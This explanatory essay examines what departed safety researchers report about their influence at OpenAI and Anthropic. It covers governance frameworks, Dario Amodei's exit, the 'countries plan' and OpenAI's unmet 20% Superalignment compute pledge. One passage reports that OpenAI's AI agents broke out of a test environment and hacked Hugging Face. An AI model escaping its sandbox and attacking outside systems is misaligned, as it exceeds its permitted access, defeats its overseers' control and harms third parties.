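# What departed AI safety researchers report about their influence inside AI labs

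## What influence means here and what leavers' accounts can show

Since 2020, a number of researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic. Most worked on safety, and many have described how much say they had in what their employers did. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a former OpenAI vice-president. These two companies and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

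OpenAI and Anthropic both warn the public about the technology they build. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings fill 94 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). People who share these worries have a reason to work at such a company. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, called OpenAI arguably the best place in the world for them to work because it had the strongest models to study, plenty of money and talent, and a good position from which to warn others. Many safety staff joined hoping to do some version of this work.

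### Who works on safety, and who decides

Safety staff do several jobs. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Policy and governance advisers work on the company's rules and on how it should prepare for more capable systems. Other staff write system cards, the safety reports that a lab publishes with a new model. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The framework named several teams, including Preparedness, Safety Systems, Security, Policy Research and Superalignment, the team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

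Nobody in these jobs has the power to launch a model or hold it back. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how far they are from that decision. Staff test a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the group also reads a Safeguards Report and judges whether the planned protections reduce the risk enough. The group then recommends launching the model, testing it further, or adding protections.

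The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and provides the resources for the process. Leadership can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's wording "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership, and the board may reverse leadership's decision.

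Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which links model capability to required safeguards. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that selects part of the board. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must approve the company's published Risk Report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little its model adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose. They suggest that Anthropic could have required board sign-off above a certain capability level, which implies that the policy does not require it for ordinary launches. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report (Anthropic, 2026).

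The published rules change by a similar route. OpenAI's advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to leadership, which decides. The company has separate rules for complying with Californian and EU law, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists who may propose updates to them: the advisory group, the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness, the chief security and compliance officers, the general counsel, and executive leadership. Ordinary researchers are not on the list, so they would have to persuade someone who is.

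### Expected and realized influence

Expected influence is what a staff member believed when joining or staying that they could change about the company's decisions. Realized influence is the decisions that went differently because of what they did, as far as the evidence shows.

Expected influence is the easier of the two to document, but people usually describe their expectations after a disappointment, when their memories have changed. A promise the company made at the time is better evidence than a recollection. This is one reason OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its computing resources to the Superalignment team matters so much.

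Realized influence is hard to observe even in principle. A person influenced a company's decision only if the company would have decided differently had that person kept quiet, and nobody ever sees what it would have decided. The right comparison is not obvious either, because a lab that had never hired a particular evaluator would probably have hired another, who might have raised the same objection. Influence can also leave no decision to examine, as when a manager drops a plan before proposing it because he knows what the evaluators will say.

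An invented case shows the difficulty. On a Monday an evaluator writes to her managers that the tests of a new model's biological knowledge are incomplete. The launch is due that Thursday. It happens a week later. At least three explanations fit:

- Her objection caused the delay. Leaders had meant to launch on time and waited because she wrote.
- The delay was coming anyway. Engineers were short of servers that week, and managers mentioned the safety tests because that sounded better.
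- Leaders did wait for the tests, but two colleagues had already asked for the same thing, so her message changed nothing.

In all three cases, she could sincerely claim two years later that she had caused the delay. Telling the cases apart would require knowing the launch calendar as it stood before that Monday, when her colleagues sent their messages, and what state the servers were in. Usually only the company has that information. If her objection did cause the delay but the team then finished the tests without altering the product, she changed only the launch date.

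Real delays are no easier to interpret. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. It came less than three months after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a widely read post on 9 September, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, credit with a surge of public attention to AI risk. The decision may have been influenced by Coxon's post, by pressure from staff who stayed, or by neither. Amodei's announcement gave the company's reason, but D* remains unknown.

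OpenAI's pause of August 2026 raises the same problem. Weeks after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was tightening its safety measures. The hack is the obvious explanation, though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted the measures were not simply a reaction to it but part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable.

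Executives face a similar problem when they try to show why they made a decision. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei answered a critic by listing decisions that involved some sacrifice for Anthropic, including the delay of a model called Mythos, and pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. He is right. A cautious decision that involves sacrifice does not by itself prove that the company is virtuous or that a safety researcher persuaded the company to make it.

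### The means a staff member has

Staff who want to change a decision can ask for resources, object before a launch, write rules, advise leaders, appeal to the board, or threaten to leave.

The scarcest resource for safety research is often compute, the processing capacity needed to train, run and study AI models. Product teams want the same chips. At OpenAI, the executive who makes the final decision on resource requests under the Preparedness Framework also decides on launches, so a safety team that needs more time and more chips depends on one person for both.

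OpenAI has a formal path for objecting to a launch, through the two reports and the advisory group. The group has committed to keeping its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours an evaluator who wants one more safeguard over one who thinks the model should not ship. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's protections among research, internal deployment and external deployment. An objection to a public launch comes at the last stage, when employees may already have been using the model for some time.

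Writing rules has further-reaching effects than objecting, because a threshold in a published framework applies to models that nobody has built yet and stays in force after the employee who drafted it leaves, for as long as leadership wants to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that slowing down alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Williams and Freund had thought an actual pause unlikely even before that, and they add that an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. Whoever drafted the commitment therefore shaped Anthropic's published policy for more than two years, but whether the policy affected any launch in that time is a separate and harder question. OpenAI's framework is no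 more permanent. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Advice leaves less evidence than any other form of influence. A conversation that changes an executive's mind may leave no written record, and the executive may later remember the idea as their own. Advisers can therefore understate their influence as easily as they can overstate it.

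The board looks like the strongest authority an employee could appeal to. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to Salib, employees revolted, Altman returned after a chaotic week, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. In May 2024 the company announced the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's account of its safety practices, the company's leadership briefs that committee on safety evaluations. An employee who thinks the briefing is wrong needs some other way to reach the directors.

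Both companies also have channels for complaints. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company carries it out. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy, and in February 2026 it added a way to make informal inquiries. These channels are much less useful to an employee who believes the rules are too weak than to one who believes the company is breaking them.

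### Voice and exit

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond to an organization in decline. They can use voice, which means complaining or proposing changes from within, or they can exit. Threatening to leave is a form of voice that is effective because the member could exit.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before resigning, he reportedly rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. Google responded that it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to NDTV, Turner objected that those commitments do not bind the company.

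People disagree about how much force the threat carries. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objections and resignations have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, partly because companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep talent if staff come to see them as the bad guys. Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, so he has an interest in showing that it works. The mechanism is still plausible, and the revolt that brought Altman back suggests that staff in large numbers can overrule a board. A researcher who leaves alone has far less bargaining power and loses any voice inside the company.

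People can also disagree about what an exit shows. Salib reasoned that people who think AI is deadly serious would give up the best position for reducing the danger only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. He rejected the possibility that safety work had become obsolete, because the two departing heads of Superalignment could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. That is a good reply, but it leaves out the other labs. Jan Leike, one of the two, went to Anthropic, and a move like that may mean only that a researcher expects more influence elsewhere.

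### The evidence

Most of what outsiders know comes from statements people made under their own names in resignation posts, essays, interviews and open letters. These people worked at the labs and have reputations at stake, but they also choose what to leave out. Some had a contractual reason to do so, since until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements tied departing employees' vested equity to their silence. This material omits people who stayed, or who left and said nothing.

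Sworn testimony is stronger evidence on any point it covers, because lying carries a penalty and a lawyer for the other side can challenge the witness, but it covers only what the lawyers ask about. Internal documents come closest to settling a question like the delayed launch, because people wrote them before they knew how the matter would end. But they tend to reach the public through lawsuits and leaks, and whoever releases them chooses which ones to release.

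Anonymous sources in the press can describe things that would get a named employee fired, but readers cannot tell how close these sources were to the decision, or whether two newspapers are relying on the same person. Compilations can also make the evidence look more plentiful than it is, because several articles may go back to one post. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, assembled "The OpenAI Files" in 2025 from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of this material had already appeared in the press.

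OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment, and even when a company does reply, it can contradict a report without settling much. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both may be describing the same reorganization in different words. It would be more useful to know who now tests the models and whether the advisory group listens to them.

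### The departures

- 2020: Dario Amodei, vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, vice-president of safety and policy, OpenAI
- May 2024: Jan Leike, co-head of the Superalignment team, OpenAI
- 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, governance team, OpenAI
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, whose three years at OpenAI and Anthropic went into pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*

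Four more people left OpenAI after Leike and Kokotajlo: Miles Brundage, a policy adviser; Steven Adler, a safety evaluator; Zoë Hitzig, a researcher; and David Robinson, who worked on launch safety reports.

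## Dario Amodei's group at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

Few safety-minded employees of a frontier lab have had as much standing as Dario Amodei had at OpenAI. He joined from Google in 2016, rose to research director, led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and dealt directly with Altman. His sister Daniela co-led the language project, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on the board. The group's experience is therefore a good test of whether access to the chief executive is enough to steer a company.

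Much of Amodei's influence depended on Altman's promises. In early 2018 Elon Musk, until then OpenAI's main funder, left, and Altman took over the leadership. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that two of the co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if he led the company badly. Keach Hagey reported this in an investigation for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished in 2026. It draws on interviews with employees of both companies and people close to their leaders.

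The other main account is *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, they had over 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the article at length, including its account of Altman's pact with his co-founders. All three men confirmed that the pact existed. Altman disputed that he had made it to get the top job, and Brockman called it an informal and altruistic offer.

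### The merge-and-assist clause

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Because it worried about a late race to build AGI that would leave no time for safety precautions, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

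Under its charter, OpenAI would be expected to stop competing with a careful rival that had, say, a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. It would instead let the rival use its staff and computers, perhaps by merging with it. This would appeal to a safety researcher because it would give the two labs one less reason to cut corners to beat each other. The charter is vague about who decides whether a rival is careful enough and how to estimate its chances. An investor who had paid for the computers might also object to a competitor using them.

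In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the charter's merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he later told Farrow and Marantz. The clause is part of one of the charter's four sections, so the figure reflects how much the clause mattered to him.

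Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman does not remember this. Thezvi, a frequent critic of OpenAI, changes their wording to "claims he does not remember", which expresses suspicion but adds no evidence.

Altman's failure to remember the quarrel is not evidence about whether Microsoft had the power to block a merger, which depends on the contract. The quarrel itself is harder to establish, since the story favours Amodei and the colleague who settled the matter is unnamed. Altman may also have lost track of one provision in a long contract and then, seven years later, forgotten the argument about it. He would not then have lied to Amodei, but his promise would have protected the clause no better than one he never meant to keep.

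The provision left in place the wording Amodei had asked for, but gave Microsoft a veto over a merger, the most complete way of acting on it. OpenAI could still have stopped competing, or assisted a rival in some way short of a merger, without Microsoft's permission. The company kept citing the promise in public as a safeguard, as in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and the charter remained binding after the company restructured in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that a newer set of principles from April 2026 does not repeat the promise to step aside.

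Having a sympathetic board member, Karnofsky, did not give the group control over the new structure either. While OpenAI was converting into a "capped profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, he objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit, but the conversion went ahead. Notes from the time record that he voted against it. The official minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt an investigation. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it produced the disputed minutes.

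### The countries plan

Staff had been more successful two years earlier in opposing a stranger proposal. In the autumn of 2017, Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on avoiding an AI arms race. Hedley suggested that the lab could help AI companies coordinate with one another, then with the US government, and eventually work toward an international regime for advanced AI.

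Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to governments. Earlier that year, according to OpenAI's own timeline, the company had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. His reason was to avoid destabilizing the world order. According to To Vima's republished account, Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

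Inside OpenAI the idea became known as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party acts to protect itself and all of them end up worse off. No government would need to pay if none of the others did, but each would pay for fear of being the one without the technology. Hedley summed up the premise as selling Putin the most destructive technology ever invented. A junior researcher who heard the plan at a company meeting remembers thinking it was insane.

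Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Then several employees talked about quitting, and OpenAI dropped the plan. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* places this "months later", but it summarizes the New Yorker article, which has "later that month" in the passage thezvi quotes.

Hedley does not think the employees persuaded anyone. He said the prospect of losing staff always had "more weight in Sam's calculations" than the thought that the plan might cause a war between great powers. If he is right, the employees changed the decision but not the leaders' view of the plan. That is still realized influence, but it lasts only as long as the company fears losing those employees.

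OpenAI had good reason to fear resignations in 2017. It had about 60 employees that year and laid off between 10 and 20 percent of them, leaving about 50. Five resignations would then have meant losing a tenth of its staff. Few researchers could do the work, and many at OpenAI had joined because they thought it was unusually principled.

Brockman says he was not serious. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that OpenAI called the New Yorker's description of the discussions "ridiculous" and said that at most people had "batted around" ideas, at a high level, for encouraging cooperation between nations. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the company also defended itself by saying it had talked about giving the technology to these governments, not selling it, which he did not find reassuring.

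This denial matters because the case for staff influence depends on the plan having been real. If Brockman was only thinking aloud, the idea would have been dropped anyway, and the employees who talked of quitting did not stop it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the idea circulated only briefly, which gives OpenAI some support. But Farrow and Marantz cite several people who were involved, documents from the time, signs that executives were growing more excited about the plan, and the conversation with a donor, which people would not usually have about a joke. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had said before the New Yorker article that he had heard "from multiple people" of a plan for a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia, according to Al-Sibai. But that is hearsay, and his informants may be the same people who later talked to Farrow and Marantz.

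On balance, the plan looks like a real proposal that OpenAI had not yet adopted. It is also the best evidence from these years that staff could stop a proposal. However, Hedley's explanation is his interpretation of Altman's motives, and a lack of interested donors could also have ended the plan.

The Microsoft deal differed from the countries plan in ways that help explain the different result. The countries plan had brought in no money when employees objected. The Microsoft deal was closing when Amodei found the provision, and removing it would have meant reopening terms with an investor whose money OpenAI wanted. In 2017 several people talked of leaving at the same time over the countries plan. In 2019 Amodei relied on a private agreement with Altman, and no report describes him or anyone else threatening to resign over the provision that June.

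### From promotion to departure

Amodei stayed at OpenAI for about another year and a half after finding the provision. In 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice-president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board in November that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. So it is hard to believe that Amodei had given up on OpenAI that summer. But the promotion came with a condition that limited his freedom to object. According to Altman's email to the board, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

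The siblings could still get their way on decisions within the research organization. Brockman had wanted to join the language project, but Amodei, the research director, was firmly opposed, and Daniela told Brockman no. When Altman asked her whether there was some way to make it work, she offered to step down as the project's head rather than accept Brockman. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in. Her offer worked much as the talk of quitting had in 2017, but it affected only who would work on language models, not the terms on which OpenAI would build or release them.

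A few months after the promotion, Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him. They denied it. He said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied saying so, and the meeting ended in shouting. The Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker give similar accounts, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. Altman told the New Yorker that he remembered it somewhat differently and had accused the two only of "political behavior".

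In the Journal's version, the plot consisted of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about Altman. If he did regard complaints to the board as a conspiracy, even his most senior researchers could not make them without risking their relationship with him.

By late 2020 a group had formed around Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. A promise from Altman had been enough to keep him in 2018, but he now wanted a role that did not depend on Altman's promises.

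During his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo that distinguished market companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, and he counted OpenAI as a market company. Weeks later he, Daniela and nearly a dozen others had left, and they went on to found Anthropic.

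### Amodei's reasons

Amodei has explained the departure several times. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he said that he and his colleagues had a different vision of how to bring powerful AI into the world, in which safety would be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He rejected the two most popular explanations for the departure. He called it "False" that his group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, though he said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied leaving over commercialization, pointing out that he had helped build and commercialize GPT-3.

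This is compatible with Amodei's anger over the merger provision, since he could believe that his chief executive had broken a promise about the deal without objecting to the deal itself. But it is evidence against any simple account in which Microsoft's veto drove Anthropic's founders out of OpenAI.

In later interviews he put more weight on distrust. In June 2026 he told Emily Chang that the disagreements about safety alone were "not sufficient to leave", because people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He found it so hard to stay because he felt that OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed, according to Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). He had already expressed distrust in the notes he kept while he worked there, writing, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The rivalry had grown much more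 bitter by 2026, however, which could have made his later account harsher.

He has also said that although he led GPT-3, the people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*. He told Fridman that he and his collaborators drove the direction of research from about 2018 to 2020. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that he had a great deal of say over what OpenAI built but much less over the conditions under which it built and released it.

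He concludes from this that it is "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", as he told Fridman. He says people who think they know a better way should leave with colleagues they trust and run a "clean experiment". If the new company does well, customers and recruits will favour its practices and competitors will copy them, which he calls a race to the top. He thinks this changes a company's behaviour far more effectively than arguing with its boss.

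Amodei has a point, but his own example of how the copying happens complicates it. He said that when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, people at other companies pushed harder for something similar where they worked. Those people were arguing inside someone else's organization. An outside example may have given them a better argument, but somebody still had to make it to their bosses, and nobody would be left there to do that if everyone followed Amodei's advice.

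The Wall Street Journal reports further motives that Amodei tends to leave out. He felt that Altman underplayed his contribution. He resented it when Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the charter, because he thought he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. He was also angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. These grievances don't make his worries about safety insincere, but they make it difficult to say how much of the conflict was about safety. A researcher with the same worries and less interest in rank might have stayed longer.

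Amodei also has a large stake in how people remember these years. He runs OpenAI's closest rival, and both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the Journal, the brand strategy inside Anthropic is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors, and a story in which its founders left a dishonest employer on principle suits that strategy. Clark, who supplied the most damaging description of the countries plan, also works at Anthropic. Amodei is open about the competition, and told Chang that the market and public opinion would show who wins. His lesson about not arguing with someone else's vision is convenient when he recruits from other labs but less so when his own employees disagree with him, as Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon later did.

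## Jan Leike and the promise of 20% of compute

Outsiders know of Altman's private promises to Amodei only from what the people involved said later. But in July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised its safety researchers 20% of compute, so readers can compare that promise with what the researchers say they received.

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced its Superalignment team. Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, wrote the announcement and led the team. They wrote that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and they gave themselves the same four years to solve its core technical challenges.

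Leike and Sutskever wanted so many chips because they planned to automate alignment research. Chatbot developers have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Leike and Sutskever expected this to stop working once models became so capable that people could no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. They proposed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at the job as a person, and run it on "vast amounts of compute". They would check that it was safe by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them, which would use chips on models that nobody could sell.

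In the spring of 2023, Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and began to argue for an in-house team, according to the New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz, which thezvi quotes at length. Farrow and Marantz put the potential value of the 20 percent at more than a billion dollars. The team had about 25 members when it ended, so a billion dollars would have come to about $40 million worth of computing per member.

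Leike tweeted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. Nearly three years later, he told Farrow and Marantz that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

His 2023 remark is a rare record of the influence he expected before he was disappointed. His 2026 remark suggests that OpenAI benefited from the promise immediately, because researchers who might have left stayed to use the chips. This does not show that Altman made the promise to keep them, since a sincere offer of a billion dollars' worth of computing would have had the same effect.

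### How OpenAI allotted the chips

The team never got its own reserve of compute. Four days after Leike published his reasons for resigning, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team had to draw on OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and so got far less than the promised amount.

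Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity on the graphics processing units that train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

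A four-year promise that depends on a quarterly budget has to be funded in 16 budget rounds. In each round, the team would compete with colleagues who had a product to launch soon, while its own deadline was in 2027. OpenAI could fall far behind on the promise without anyone deciding to break it, if more urgent work took priority each quarter.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the four were counting chips rather than computing power, the team's share of computing power was even smaller, because older chips do less work.

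The researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage thezvi quotes, it doesn't give its own figure for the team's share of compute.

The two articles may draw on fewer than ten people, since the team was small and Kahn's half-dozen sources could overlap considerably with the New Yorker's four. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements at the time put at risk if they criticized the company. Tech Brew repeats the 1 to 2 percent figure, but it was summarizing the New Yorker and adds no independent support.

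Leike complained to Murati about the shortage. According to Farrow and Marantz, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This account is second-hand, and only one of Leike and Murati is known to have spoken to the New Yorker about the team. If it is accurate, it is better evidence about the promise than the percentages are, because it suggests that Murati did not expect OpenAI to provide the chips. If she had, she could have told Leike when they would arrive.

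### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or 1 to 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends heavily on which of these it meant.

Let C be all the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To make this concrete, suppose that C was 10,000 chips (an invented number). The three readings then give:

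- **20 percent in every year:** the team has 2,000 chips for four years.
- **20 percent in total, spread evenly:** the team has 500 chips for four years, or 5 percent of C.
- **20 percent in total, mostly at the end:** the team has 100 to 200 chips for three years, then 1,400 to 1,700 in the fourth.

Giving the team 20 percent in every year takes the most compute of these, at 8,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. Both ways of spreading a 20 percent total come to 2,000. So people who agree on the words "20%", "secured to date" and "four years" can still disagree by a factor of four about how much compute OpenAI owed.

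C also stays fixed while the company buys more chips. If OpenAI's fleet tripled in the year after the announcement, which is an illustrative assumption and not a figure from OpenAI, it would have reached 3C, or 30,000 chips, by July 2024. The team's 2,000 chips would have fallen from 20 percent of the fleet to 6.7 percent, and 500 chips from 5 percent to 1.7 percent, even if OpenAI took none away.

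A reported share of 1 to 2 percent could therefore mean 100 to 200 chips if it is a share of C, or 300 to 600 if it is a share of the tripled fleet.

| Reading | Owed in the first year, as a share of C | The same chips as a share of 3C | Would 1–2% of C be enough? | Would 1–2% of 3C be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of C in every year | 20% | 6.7% | No | No |
| 20% of C in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | No | Only from 1.7% upwards |
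| 20% of C in total, mostly in year four | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% | Yes, so far | Yes, so far |

If OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured at the time of the promise, and promised that amount every year, it broke the promise whether the 2 percent share is measured against that compute or against the current fleet. Two percent of the current fleet would equal the promised amount only if the fleet had grown tenfold in less than a year.

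The even spread is harder to judge. If the team's 1 to 2 percent was a share of C, it got between a fifth and two-fifths of what OpenAI owed it. If it was a share of a tripled fleet, 2 percent is slightly more than OpenAI owed, and 1 percent is three-fifths of it. Farrow and Marantz wrote of "the company's compute", which most naturally means the fleet at the time, so the larger fleet may well be the right basis for comparison.

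But using the tripled fleet makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because the team lasted only ten months and the fleet would have been growing throughout. With steady growth at that rate, 500 chips would have been 5 percent of the fleet in July 2023, about 3 percent at Christmas and 2 percent in May 2024. A team that got 1 to 2 percent all along would have been short of the even spread until nearly the end. No published account gives the team's share month by month, so this can't be checked.

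Kahn's sources were clearer about the denominator, saying the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured as of July 2023. That is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't keep the promise on its most demanding reading. OpenAI could still have kept it by spreading the compute evenly over four years, because 5 percent a year isn't close to 20 percent either. Kahn's headline, that OpenAI "never delivered", therefore goes a little further than his sources' comparison alone supports.

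The reading most favourable to OpenAI lets the company leave most of the compute to the fourth year, so it cannot break its promise until July 2027. This reading has some support, because the heavy use of compute in the research plan comes after the team has built its automated researcher, and a new team of two dozen people might struggle to make good use of thousands of chips in its first months.

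However, the account from Kahn's sources doesn't fit such a schedule very well. The team was asking for chips, presumably because it had experiments to run, and OpenAI refused. Nobody told the team that its compute would arrive later, and OpenAI then closed the team in the first of the four years. A promise to provide most of the chips in the fourth year would also have required only a small share of OpenAI's fleet by then. If the fleet kept tripling every year, it would be 27 times C after three years, and 17 percent of C would be about 0.6 percent of it.

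Thezvi's heading for this episode is "Superalignment Was Always Fake". The evidence also fits a less damning explanation, that OpenAI's leaders meant the promise when they made it but had never worked out what it would require or which teams would have to give up chips. Murati's reported answer is compatible with both explanations. It seems unlikely that OpenAI had a schedule and was keeping to it.

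Leike and Sutskever bear some responsibility for the promise's vagueness. They wrote the announcement, and they had the most to gain from stating how many chips the team would have by the end of 2023. Perhaps they asked to include a number and Altman refused, or perhaps they assumed they would not need one because Sutskever was chief scientist and sat on the board.

### The board crisis of November 2023

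The second possibility is plausible because, according to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He lost that influence over five days in November 2023, in a dispute that the published evidence suggests had little to do with compute.

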